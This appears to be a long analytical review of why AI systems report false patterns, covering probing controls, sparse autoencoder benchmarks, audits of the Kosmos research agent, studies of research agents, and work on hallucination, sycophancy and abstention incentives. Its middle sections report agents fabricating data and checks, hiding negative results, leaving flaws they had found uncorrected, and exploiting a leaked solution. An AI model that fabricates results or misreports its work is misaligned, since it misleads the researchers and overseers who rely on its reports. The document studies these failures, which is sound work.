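- **Places.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The final layers clearly beat the random networks.

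The sentiment result means that this probe provides no evidence that BERT's training added information about sentiment. BERT may still have such information. Even a random network gives each word a consistent representation, so a probe can presumably learn which words tend to occur in bad reviews.

The result for places depends on what the researchers randomised. They randomised Pythia's later layers but kept its trained embeddings, from which a probe could already predict about 45% of the variation in coordinates. After the random layers, the probe could predict only about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random baseline. The test therefore shows that the later layers add geographical information, but much of it was already in the embeddings. The test doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers questions.

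### When several explanations fit

Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and comparing a result with random networks would not solve it. Suppose an input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output is still correct and concludes that A produces it. Another researcher switches off A and concludes that B does.

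To settle the disagreement, the researchers need a different experiment, not more data from these ones. If they set A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 similarly rules out the explanation that only A matters. In a large network, it is much harder to know which experiments would distinguish between the explanations.

### Better scores and a harder comparison

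Some newer measures do distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares the features of autoencoders trained on the image model CLIP with concepts annotated in photographs. Its scores fell sharply when the researchers used an untrained autoencoder or random activity, whereas scores common in earlier work failed this check. The control concerns the autoencoder rather than CLIP, so it doesn't show what the new scores would be for an untrained image model.

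In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and advised against using two of them. The others varied more than researchers had assumed when the same autoencoder was retested with a different random seed. Korznikov and colleagues took their probing test from SAEBench, so differences as small as the one between 0.69 and 0.72 are hard to interpret.

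A tool can also find real features but reveal nothing that researchers couldn't learn more easily without it. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* compares predictions of a model's behaviour made with and without access to its internal activity. Predictors that could query a sparse autoencoder five times, or use either of two other interpretability tools, did no better than those that had only the transcript.

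## Autonomous research systems and false discoveries

An autonomous research system proposes its own hypotheses, while a data-analysis agent normally gets its question from a person. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a broad objective and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Scientists who worked with the system estimated that a long run did about six months of their own research. Every statement in its reports cites code or a publication, so readers can trace where it came from, but it may still be a false discovery.

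### Three hypotheses in radiation biology

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed from public data on radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets. This serves a similar purpose to the shuffled-data checks, because a result that random genes often match is not evidence that the chosen genes are special.

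| Claim by Kosmos | Sample | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
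| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% | Plausible |

The first hypothesis concerns p53, a protein that switches on other genes when DNA is damaged. Kosmos proposed that cells with more active damage-response genes before irradiation would have a stronger p53 response afterwards. The correlation was weak and was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

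Four cell lines are too few to test this. Four items have 24 possible rank orders, and 18 of them (75%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%, so the data couldn't have supported the hypothesis at the 5% level. They can't refute it either. Kosmos was wrong to present the hypothesis as a discovery, but Nusrat and Nusrat call it refuted when "unsupported" would be more accurate.

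CDO1 has the strongest result, but the comparison with random genes is valid only if Kosmos chose CDO1 without first searching the data for high correlations. With 16 cell lines, about 25 in 10,000 unrelated genes would show a correlation of 0.70 or more in either direction by chance. In the audit, 39 of 10,000 random genes did at least as well as CDO1. A search through thousands of genes would probably find several like it even if none of them affected the response. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that published research on metabolism and stress may have guided Kosmos to CDO1, which would make this less of a concern.

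The prostate signature predicted the order in which patients relapsed only modestly better than guessing, with a concordance index (the equivalent of the AUC for this kind of ordering) of 0.613. Patients whose score was one unit higher had 2.46 times the risk of relapse (the hazard ratio), but 37% of the random gene sets had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore classified the result as uncertain.

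The two measures don't necessarily conflict. The hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score, so unless an analyst rescales the scores, a gene set whose score barely varies between patients can have a large ratio and still rank the patients poorly. The signature may predict relapse simply because it reflects how fast the cancer cells divide, as many other gene sets do.

Nusrat and Nusrat summarise the audit as one well-supported discovery, one plausible result and one false one. Counting OGT, which they leave out, two of the four separate claims failed. The sample is small and comes from a single field. More importantly, the audit used the same datasets that Kosmos had analysed, so it can't show whether the CDO1 correlation is a chance pattern.

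### The accuracy reported by the developers

Mitchener and colleagues asked experts to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements about data analysis, 82.1% for statements about published research, and 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation.

The interpretations are the closest to discoveries. Judging by the percentages, there were only 19 of them, and 11 were accurate, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

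The experts counted a statement as accurate if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. But a second analysis of the same data can reproduce a chance pattern too, so the 85.5% mainly measures whether Kosmos described its data correctly. The audit used the stricter test of whether the results were better than chance would produce, so its count of one in three doesn't contradict the developers' figure.

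In a study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos's interpretation went further than the data. Kosmos found changes in the building blocks of DNA and RNA and concluded that the brain was recycling them instead of making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues note that the data contained only the amounts present at one moment, and that settling the question would require measurements over time.

### False findings and fabricated data

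A system can reach a false finding by analysing real measurements. Fabricated data don't come from measurements, so anyone with the system's code and logs can identify them without a new experiment.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of error among 28 incidents involving the group's own climate and environmental agents. In one incident, a system subtracted a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's projection of the future and treated the difference as climate change. Both datasets were real, but the difference also included the model's usual error. This mistake accounted for most of the drying the system reported for one region.

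In another incident, agents failed to download climate data, so they generated random numbers instead and stored them in variables named as if they held climate-model output. An analysis of such variables would look normal to a reader who saw only the final figures. The group's software now blocks code that does this, and has done so in practice.

In a similar failure, an agent reached an archive that required payment and made up the data it couldn't download. A person noticed only when reading the final answer. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against estimating failure rates from their list, because they collected the incidents to illustrate types of failure.

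In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents on 100 research tasks each and had a judge running Claude Opus 5 examine the code, logs, data and reports. It found fabricated results in 125 of the 800 runs (15.6%). Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each fabricated results in 3 of their 100 runs, while Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36.

This kind of fabrication occurred in nearly one run in six on average, which is too often to call it rare, as Fei and colleagues do. The description is reasonable for the two Claude models, although 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Invented methods or citations were more common, appearing in 39.0% of all runs, from 14% for Opus 4.8 to 66% for GPT-5 mini.

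An agent running MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several studies of weight gain. One study's numbers were in images that the agent's tool couldn't read, and the tool returned a message that it could not make them up. The agent then wrote code that filled in the missing averages from assumed values. For one dose, it reported a reduction of 2.55 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.047. The agent labeled the step a reconstruction, and some of its other numbers were real.

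DeepSeek-V4-Pro fabricated a check in a study of historical texts. It reported that a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from another confirmed the main analysis, but the code contained no such catalogue. A separate automatic grader gave the work full marks without comparing the report with the code.

Overstated conclusions were far more common than fabricated results. The judge found that agents exaggerated findings or hid negative results in 78.1% of runs. In 82.5% of runs, an agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and left it uncorrected. One agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's energy use 22.4% better than a neural network, but the network had barely learned anything and explained only 7.6% of the variation. The agent called the headline result "uninterpretable" in its own review, yet still opened the abstract with it.

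These rates are uncertain. Human experts also labelled 50 runs and agreed with about 85% of the failures that the judge reported in them, but Fei and colleagues don't give separate figures for fabrication. The judge was also instructed to report 25 to 40 problems per run, which may have inflated the counts.

### The share of positive findings that are true

Even a system that never fabricates data and runs every test correctly can produce mostly false discoveries. Suppose it tests N hypotheses and a share π of them are true. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true effect, and α is its false-positive rate. The expected numbers of positive findings are

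true positives = N × π × power

false positives = N × (1 − π) × α.

Dividing the true positives by all positives gives the share that are true:

π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

If one in ten of 1,000 hypotheses is true, tests with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold detect 80 of the 100 true ones and wrongly accept 45 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of the 125 positive findings (64%) are true. If one in a hundred is true, the same tests detect 8 of the 10 true ones and wrongly accept about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only 14% of the positive findings are true. John Ioannidis made this kind of calculation well known in 2005 with *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*.

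A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by power/α, which is 16 here. Most positive findings are therefore true only if more than one in 17 of the hypotheses tested is true.

This matters for systems that generate hypotheses with little effort. A team with time to test 20 ideas will probably choose the most plausible ones, but a system that can test thousands will also test less plausible ones. Suppose the system goes from testing 100 hypotheses, of which 10% are true, to testing 10,000, of which 1% are true. True discoveries rise from 8 to 80, but false ones rise from about 5 to 495. Someone has to separate the true from the false, which can be expensive if each check needs a laboratory.

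Reporting only the best of five independent tests raises the false positive rate (α) from 5% to 23%. If one hypothesis in ten is true and power stays at 80%, the share of positive findings that are true falls from 64% to 28%.

Replication instead raises the share of discoveries that are true. If the 80 true and 495 false discoveries go through a second test on new data, with the same power and threshold, about 64 true and 25 false ones remain, so 72% are true. A third test raises this to about 98%.

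### Asking agents to refute their own claims

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that every observational claim made with an agent's help should come with serious attempts to refute it. The agent would look for other explanations, such as a biased sample, measurement error or an arbitrary choice in the analysis, and run the checks most likely to show that the claim is wrong. Authors would submit code that others can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main conclusion.

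Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey to show how easily agents can support a desired result. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relation. The first reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported a p-value of 0.855.

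The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small relation. An agent asked to find no evidence of a relation can easily do so with an imprecise analysis. The experiment still shows that two agents can report opposite headline findings from the same dataset.

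The case for optimism is that agents also make findings easier to check. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers used to skip refutation attempts because they took time, and that this excuse is weaker when an agent can run them with almost no effort. The comparisons with random genes in the Kosmos audit support this, since they required only public data and a computer. Kosmos could have run them itself before reporting its hypotheses. Agents could also repeat an analysis on a second public dataset where one exists, which would count as a real replication.

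Fa and Culjak haven't tested whether their standard reduces false discoveries, and Fei and colleagues' results suggest two ways it could fail. First, an agent can choose tests that its claim is sure to survive. The judge found hypotheses that were impossible to disprove in 44.6% of runs. One agent claimed that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field. It would have counted the claim as disproved only if more than half of the papers combined all three, but its own search terms found all three in about 0.67% of papers. Second, an agent can find a fatal flaw in its claim and still report the claim. A separate reviewer with the authority to hold back the report until the agent changes it would address both problems better than self-criticism.

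Reviewers also need the logs and code behind a paper. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model detected planted methodological errors with 55% accuracy from the paper alone, and with 82% accuracy when it also had the logs and code. Access to these records should help most with detecting fabrication. It should help less with chance patterns, because if a single, correctly run test finds one, the logs contain no sign of a problem.

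Some systems build checks into the research process. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an agent that records its hypotheses, alternative explanations and evidence. After each analysis, it marks every hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or undecided, and it keeps weakly supported claims provisional. On 31 of 40 datasets, a judge preferred its claims to those of the closest competing system. The share of its claims rated both well supported and valuable was 6.25 percentage points higher.

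A language model assigned these scores by checking whether each claim matched the output of the analysis. A claim based on a chance pattern could easily pass that check, so the results show better agreement between claims and analyses but don't measure how many claims are true. POPPER, which selects its tests before seeing the data, controls false positives more directly. But Fa and Culjak point out that it also works only with existing databases and runs no physical experiments.

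### Fields where a result can be checked outright

Bad hypotheses do less harm in fields that can reliably reject them. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. A false proof almost never passes, so α is close to zero, and practically all accepted results are true even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

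Software comes close to this, because an agent can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Fa and Culjak argue that each failed test rules out a wrong program, whereas more analysis of the same dataset tends to add plausible stories. But a test checks only what its designers specified. In Fei and colleagues' study, one agent had to learn the solution of an equation from examples, but the instructions happened to mention the exact solution. The agent submitted that formula without reading the examples. Its error was almost zero, but this result didn't show whether the agent could learn from data.

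Researchers can also make an empirical question fully checkable by simulating a world whose laws they wrote. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 118 problems in two versions. In one version, the models looked for formulas in real scientific data. In the other, they ran experiments in a simulator based on a hidden variant of a published formula. The best model, GPT-6, averaged 72% on recovering the hidden formula's structure, and a model that found only the published part would score 50%.

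With real data there was no hidden formula to compare against, so a judge tested whether each answer met known scientific constraints. Fit to unseen data was a weak guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same data differed in fit, the better-fitting one met more constraints only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem included a resonance peak, a sharp rise at a particular energy, that doesn't exist.

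In most empirical work, the known constraints don't settle the question and nobody knows the answer in advance. Testing whether CDO1 predicts the response to radiation would require irradiating new cell lines, just as checking a fold predicted by AlphaFold 3 requires a laboratory measurement. Fa and Culjak expect that agents with access to automated laboratories will eventually design and run such experiments. They advise treating an agent's results in empirical fields as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

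## Which explanation fits which case

Researchers can look for the cause of a false pattern by changing one thing and measuring the error rate again. Each of the four explanations predicts that a different change will matter:

- If the network's inductive bias is responsible, a network with a different design should make fewer or different errors after training on the same data.
- If the training objective is responsible, the rate should change when training rewards different outputs, even if the design and the prompt stay the same.
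- If the prompt is responsible, rewording it should change the rate without any change to the weights.
- If the way people collected or searched the data is responsible, the rate should fall with balanced data or fewer analyses, and other models should make the same error on the same data.

Adding training examples is hard to classify under this list. When researchers added silent clips to Whisper's training, the formula for scoring its outputs stayed the same, but the clips changed which outputs scored well. The table lists such changes as evidence about the training objective, unless they removed a misleading relation from the data.

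| Case | Kind of error | What changed the rate | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, random labels | Chance pattern | Dropout at suitable strengths limited the fitting | Training that rewards fitting every label, in a network with the capacity to fit noise |
| Image classifiers, noise images | Invented pattern | Training on noise with equal probabilities as the target: confidence 82.5% → 10% | Training objective |
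| Language models, random numbers | Mostly invented pattern | Permission to answer "random": false rules 73.2% → 22.0% | Prompt |
| Language models, equal groups | Disputed | Equal group sizes: choice of the originally smaller community up by 16 to 35 points | Unclear |
| Whisper, silence | Invented pattern | Balanced training on silence and speech: words on silent clips 61.9% → 2.4% in the best model | Training objective |
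| Vision-language models, unsuitable images | Invented pattern | Blank and wrong images in training: mirages 44.7% → 6.1% | Training objective |
| AlphaFold 3, disordered regions | Invented pattern | Predicted loops in training: a large reduction | Training objective and diffusion design |
| Medical classifiers | Shortcut | Rebalancing: AUC with the relation reversed 0.46 → 0.84 | Data collection |
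| Agents, shuffled data | Chance pattern or misread p-value | E-values instead of Fisher's test: false positives 31.1% → 10.3% on one set | Search |
| Agents asked for a compelling finding | Chance pattern | Correction for selection: false positives 98% → 5.1% | Prompt and search |
| Autoencoders on random networks | Regularity in the text, credited to the network | Noise in place of word embeddings: naming score 0.79 → 0.50 in the trained network | Data |
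| Autonomous research systems | Chance pattern or fabrication | No measured intervention | Unclear |

A fix that works doesn't always reveal the cause. Correcting for selection made the reported p-values more accurate, but the agent still searched for a striking result.

Inductive bias appears less often than the other explanations partly because few of these studies changed only the network's design. The clearest evidence is the network that told stars from moons by their location, a shortcut that a convolutional network couldn't have taken. With proteins, the design is only part of the cause, since AlphaFold 2, which doesn't use diffusion, also placed disordered residues in helices.

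### Why guessing can pay

A training objective could favour false patterns if it rewards any answer more than no answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about false answers in general, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.

Suppose 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once. By a method of Alan Turing's, there is then about a 20% chance that the next birthday someone mentions isn't in the text. A model that matches the statistics of its text will therefore state birthdays that aren't in the text about 20% of the time, and a guessed date is right once in 365 times. The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would predict ordinary text badly.

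More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate true statements from false ones in an equal mix of both. V/E is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of false ones. For a birthday, it is 2/364 if "I don't know" counts as valid. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. If nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, the misclassification rate can approach one half, and a well-calibrated model will then get nearly every answer wrong. The theorem holds for any network design.

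After pretraining, developers train the model further and compare it with others on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Any guess that could be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01 rather than 0.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

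p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 75% the expected score is exactly zero, and at 60% it is −0.6, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that corresponds to t = 2/3.)

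Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers only as right or wrong. Language models grade four of the ten and may sometimes give full marks to a confident wrong answer.

The argument needs a further assumption to explain false patterns, because "there is no pattern" can be a correct answer and earn credit. One such assumption is that questions without a pattern were rare in training. Suppose they made up only 2% of the pattern questions, and a new series is ten times as likely to occur if it is random as if it follows a rule. The odds that the series is random are then 0.02 × 10 to 0.98, a probability of about 17%. If some rule has a 30% chance of being right, proposing it earns more credit on average than answering "random".

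This could explain the rules that fitted the random numbers, but most of the rules contradicted the numbers in the prompt. Proposing those rules would earn credit only if the grader didn't check them against the numbers.

### Objections to the guessing argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute false answers to the transformer, the design behind most language models. They argue that a transformer must always produce a continuation and can't detect when its text no longer matches the facts, so better incentives would change its behavior only superficially. In their experiments, an external program checked the model's claims against a store of facts and blocked any it couldn't confirm. They report that this prevented all false answers.

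Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiments show that an outside check can work where the facts are available, but they don't show that training can't work. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce "I don't know" as a pattern in text, since it is also a continuation. One model stopped describing blank images after being trained on them, with no change to its basic design. An external store of facts would also help little with a new series of random numbers.

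A better objection is that the argument doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from incentives and how much from inability. The number of benchmarks is also indirect evidence, because a developer can score answers differently in training and in public tests.

Experiments that change the reward are more informative. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with a reward for declining unanswerable questions, which improved its handling of them while losing few correct answers. A version trained on written examples refused even more unanswerable questions, but it also wrongly refused the most answerable ones among the trained versions. Before any of this training, one unanswerable example in the prompt was enough to make the model abstain. The original model could therefore already decline, and either the reward or the prompt could make it do so.

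*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence q with each answer, and subtracts (q − 1)² from the reward if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the model has a probability p of being right, its best choice is to state q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, so this reward encourages the model to guess and state its confidence honestly rather than stay silent.

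### The same model before and after instruction training

Another way to test the training explanation is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with versions of it trained to follow instructions. No one appears to have published such a comparison on random number series. The closest studies use questions with missing information and requests for sources.

*AbstentionBench* compares the base model Llama 3.1 8B with successive versions of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from it. Abstention improved on most kinds of unanswerable question as the model was trained on written examples and then on preferences between answers. But it became rarer on questions that lacked necessary details, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unknown weight. Most of that drop happened during training on the written examples, perhaps because few of them included questions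 with missing details.

The last training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention. In other models, training to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. These models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. This is consistent with training that rewards answers, since the problem had already appeared in their reasoning.

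In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested three families of models, each with a base version and three trained ones, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. On questions about real but obscure sources, the estimated share of responses with false citations rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions.

The base models look better on false citations than they were, because they rarely cited anything. One produced a citation in only 5.3% of its responses, compared with about 76% for its final version. Most of the rise in false citations happened while the models were learning from written examples, before any training on preferences or verified answers, so a reward for guessing in those later stages can't explain that part of the rise. The models may have learned to produce answers that look like the examples, including their sources.

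Naboulsi predicted that a reward for guessing would make false citations increase faster on obscure sources than on well-known ones, but they increased about equally fast on both. Naboulsi therefore considers the reward a possible but unproven cause, since ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results.

The prompt had opposite effects before and after training:

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
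|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

These are the estimated shares of responses with false citations. A request for a long answer that didn't mention sources raised the trained models' rate much less, so length doesn't explain the effect. Nor is the prompt an alternative to training as an explanation here, because the request for citations increased false ones only after training. (Naboulsi later added another base model, which did invent more when asked.)

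### Training towards agreement

A request to explain "the regularity" in random numbers implies that the person believes there is one, so a model that tends to agree with people will look for a rule. Researchers call the tendency to agree sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues linked it to training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly.

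*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) shows how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can magnify a small bias in the ratings. Agreement increases if the original model's answers that endorse the user's belief tend to have higher predicted ratings than its other answers. A standard mathematical description of this training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results, where r is the answer's predicted rating and β is how strongly the training favors high ratings.

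Suppose the original model agrees half the time, and raters give agreeing answers 0.6 and other answers 0.4. Agreement rises to 73% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 20. If raters preferred corrections by the same margin, agreement would fall just as fast, so the harm comes from the ratings as well as the method.

An example in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) shows how a model can invent a pattern by agreeing with a false hint. GPT-5.1 was asked how much eight apples cost at $2 each and was given the false hint that the answer was 19. It correctly calculated 16, then attributed the other $3 to a fee for shopping bags that the question never mentioned.

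*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before answering generally reduced sycophancy in models' final decisions, but that models sometimes justified agreeing with the user by making calculation errors or giving one-sided arguments.

A study that counts only "yes" answers could mistake a preference for a word, or for the first option, for sycophancy. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tended to choose the word "no" in English, whether it meant agreement or disagreement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of the verdict, the word and the order of the options, using 1.35 million trials with ten models, and finds that the source of the bias differed between models.

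### Problems with no solution

One test in *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* gives models self-contradictory math problems instead of yes-or-no questions. The problems come from a modified version of iGSM, a program that generates school-level word problems. The contradictions rule out any solution, so a model that offers one has reported something that doesn't exist.

GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, gave sycophantic answers on 36.03% of the problems, and on 70.24% after the researchers excluded problems beyond its competence. If none of its answers to the excluded problems counted as sycophantic, those problems made up about half of the total. The exclusion matters because a model may give a solution without noticing the contradiction, which is a failure of reasoning rather than sycophancy.

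The researchers also applied SimPO, a preference-training method, and the number of these failures increased. This supports the training explanation more directly than a comparison between companies' models would, although contradictory problems aren't random data. Steering the models' internal activity reduced the failures.

A related benchmark, *BrokenMath* (2025), asks models to prove theorems that researchers have altered to be false. According to *Are you the asshole?*, a news report on the study, GPT-5 accepted the false statement in 29% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 70.2%. Telling the models to check the problem first reduced DeepSeek's rate to 36.1% but helped the GPT models much less. Models also accepted false statements more often when they couldn't solve the original problem, so ability and the prompt both contributed.

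### Guessing rates of leading models

If guessing came only from a lack of ability, the most capable models should guess least. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

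The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. In October 2026, it was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The company removed questions that had become too easy in October, so the figures come from different sets of questions, but questions that nearly every model answers correctly hardly affect the rate. All three are leading models, so capability doesn't determine how often a model guesses.

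The rate can also differ greatly between models from the same company. At OpenAI, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy.

A low guessing rate isn't a sign of high capability either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model can reach 0% by never answering. The benchmark's net score discourages this by adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. This scoring corresponds to t = 0.5 in the formula by Kalai and colleagues.

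In at least one prominent ranking, therefore, guessing no longer always raises a model's expected score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in the company's overall index and a low guessing rate another 5%. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% guessing rate, one more guess raises the expected index score only if it has at least a 77% chance of being right.

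The tests measure recall of facts, so they don't show how often these models would invent a rule for random numbers. A model may abstain when asked for an obscure date but still report a pattern in every series. The rates also don't show why the models differ, because the companies could have used different training data, rewards or network designs.

### Where the causes combine

Some false patterns need two causes together. A hospital marker becomes a shortcut because the data link it to the disease and because training quickly increases the weight of an easy feature. Balancing the data would remove the link, and a network that couldn't detect the marker wouldn't learn the shortcut even from unbalanced data. Since removing either cause would prevent the error, there is no general answer to which one accounts for more of it.

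The experiment on agents with opposite beliefs also combined two causes, a stated belief and a search through 100 analyses, so it can't separate their effects.

How well permission to abstain works also depends on the model. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on all 100 questions that lacked evidence when told to do so, while GPT-3.5 abstained on 62. In another test, the same instruction made GPT-4o decline 10% of questions it could have answered. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for a person's birthday "if you know" and got a different wrong date each time.

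When asked for the rule behind random numbers, models usually propose one. The permission experiment shows that the prompt affects this tendency, but the tendency itself could come from puzzles in the pretraining text, written examples of helpful answers, a reward for guessing or a preference for agreement. The evidence can't distinguish between these sources, because any of them would lead a model to look for a rule when someone asks for one.

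An experiment could test whether false rules come from pretraining or from a reward for guessing. Researchers would train copies of one base model in different ways, then give the base model and every copy the same random series, with and without permission to answer "random". If the base model proposed rules as often as the trained copies, pretraining would be the likely source. If false rules became common only in copies trained without a penalty for wrong answers, the reward for guessing would be a better explanation.
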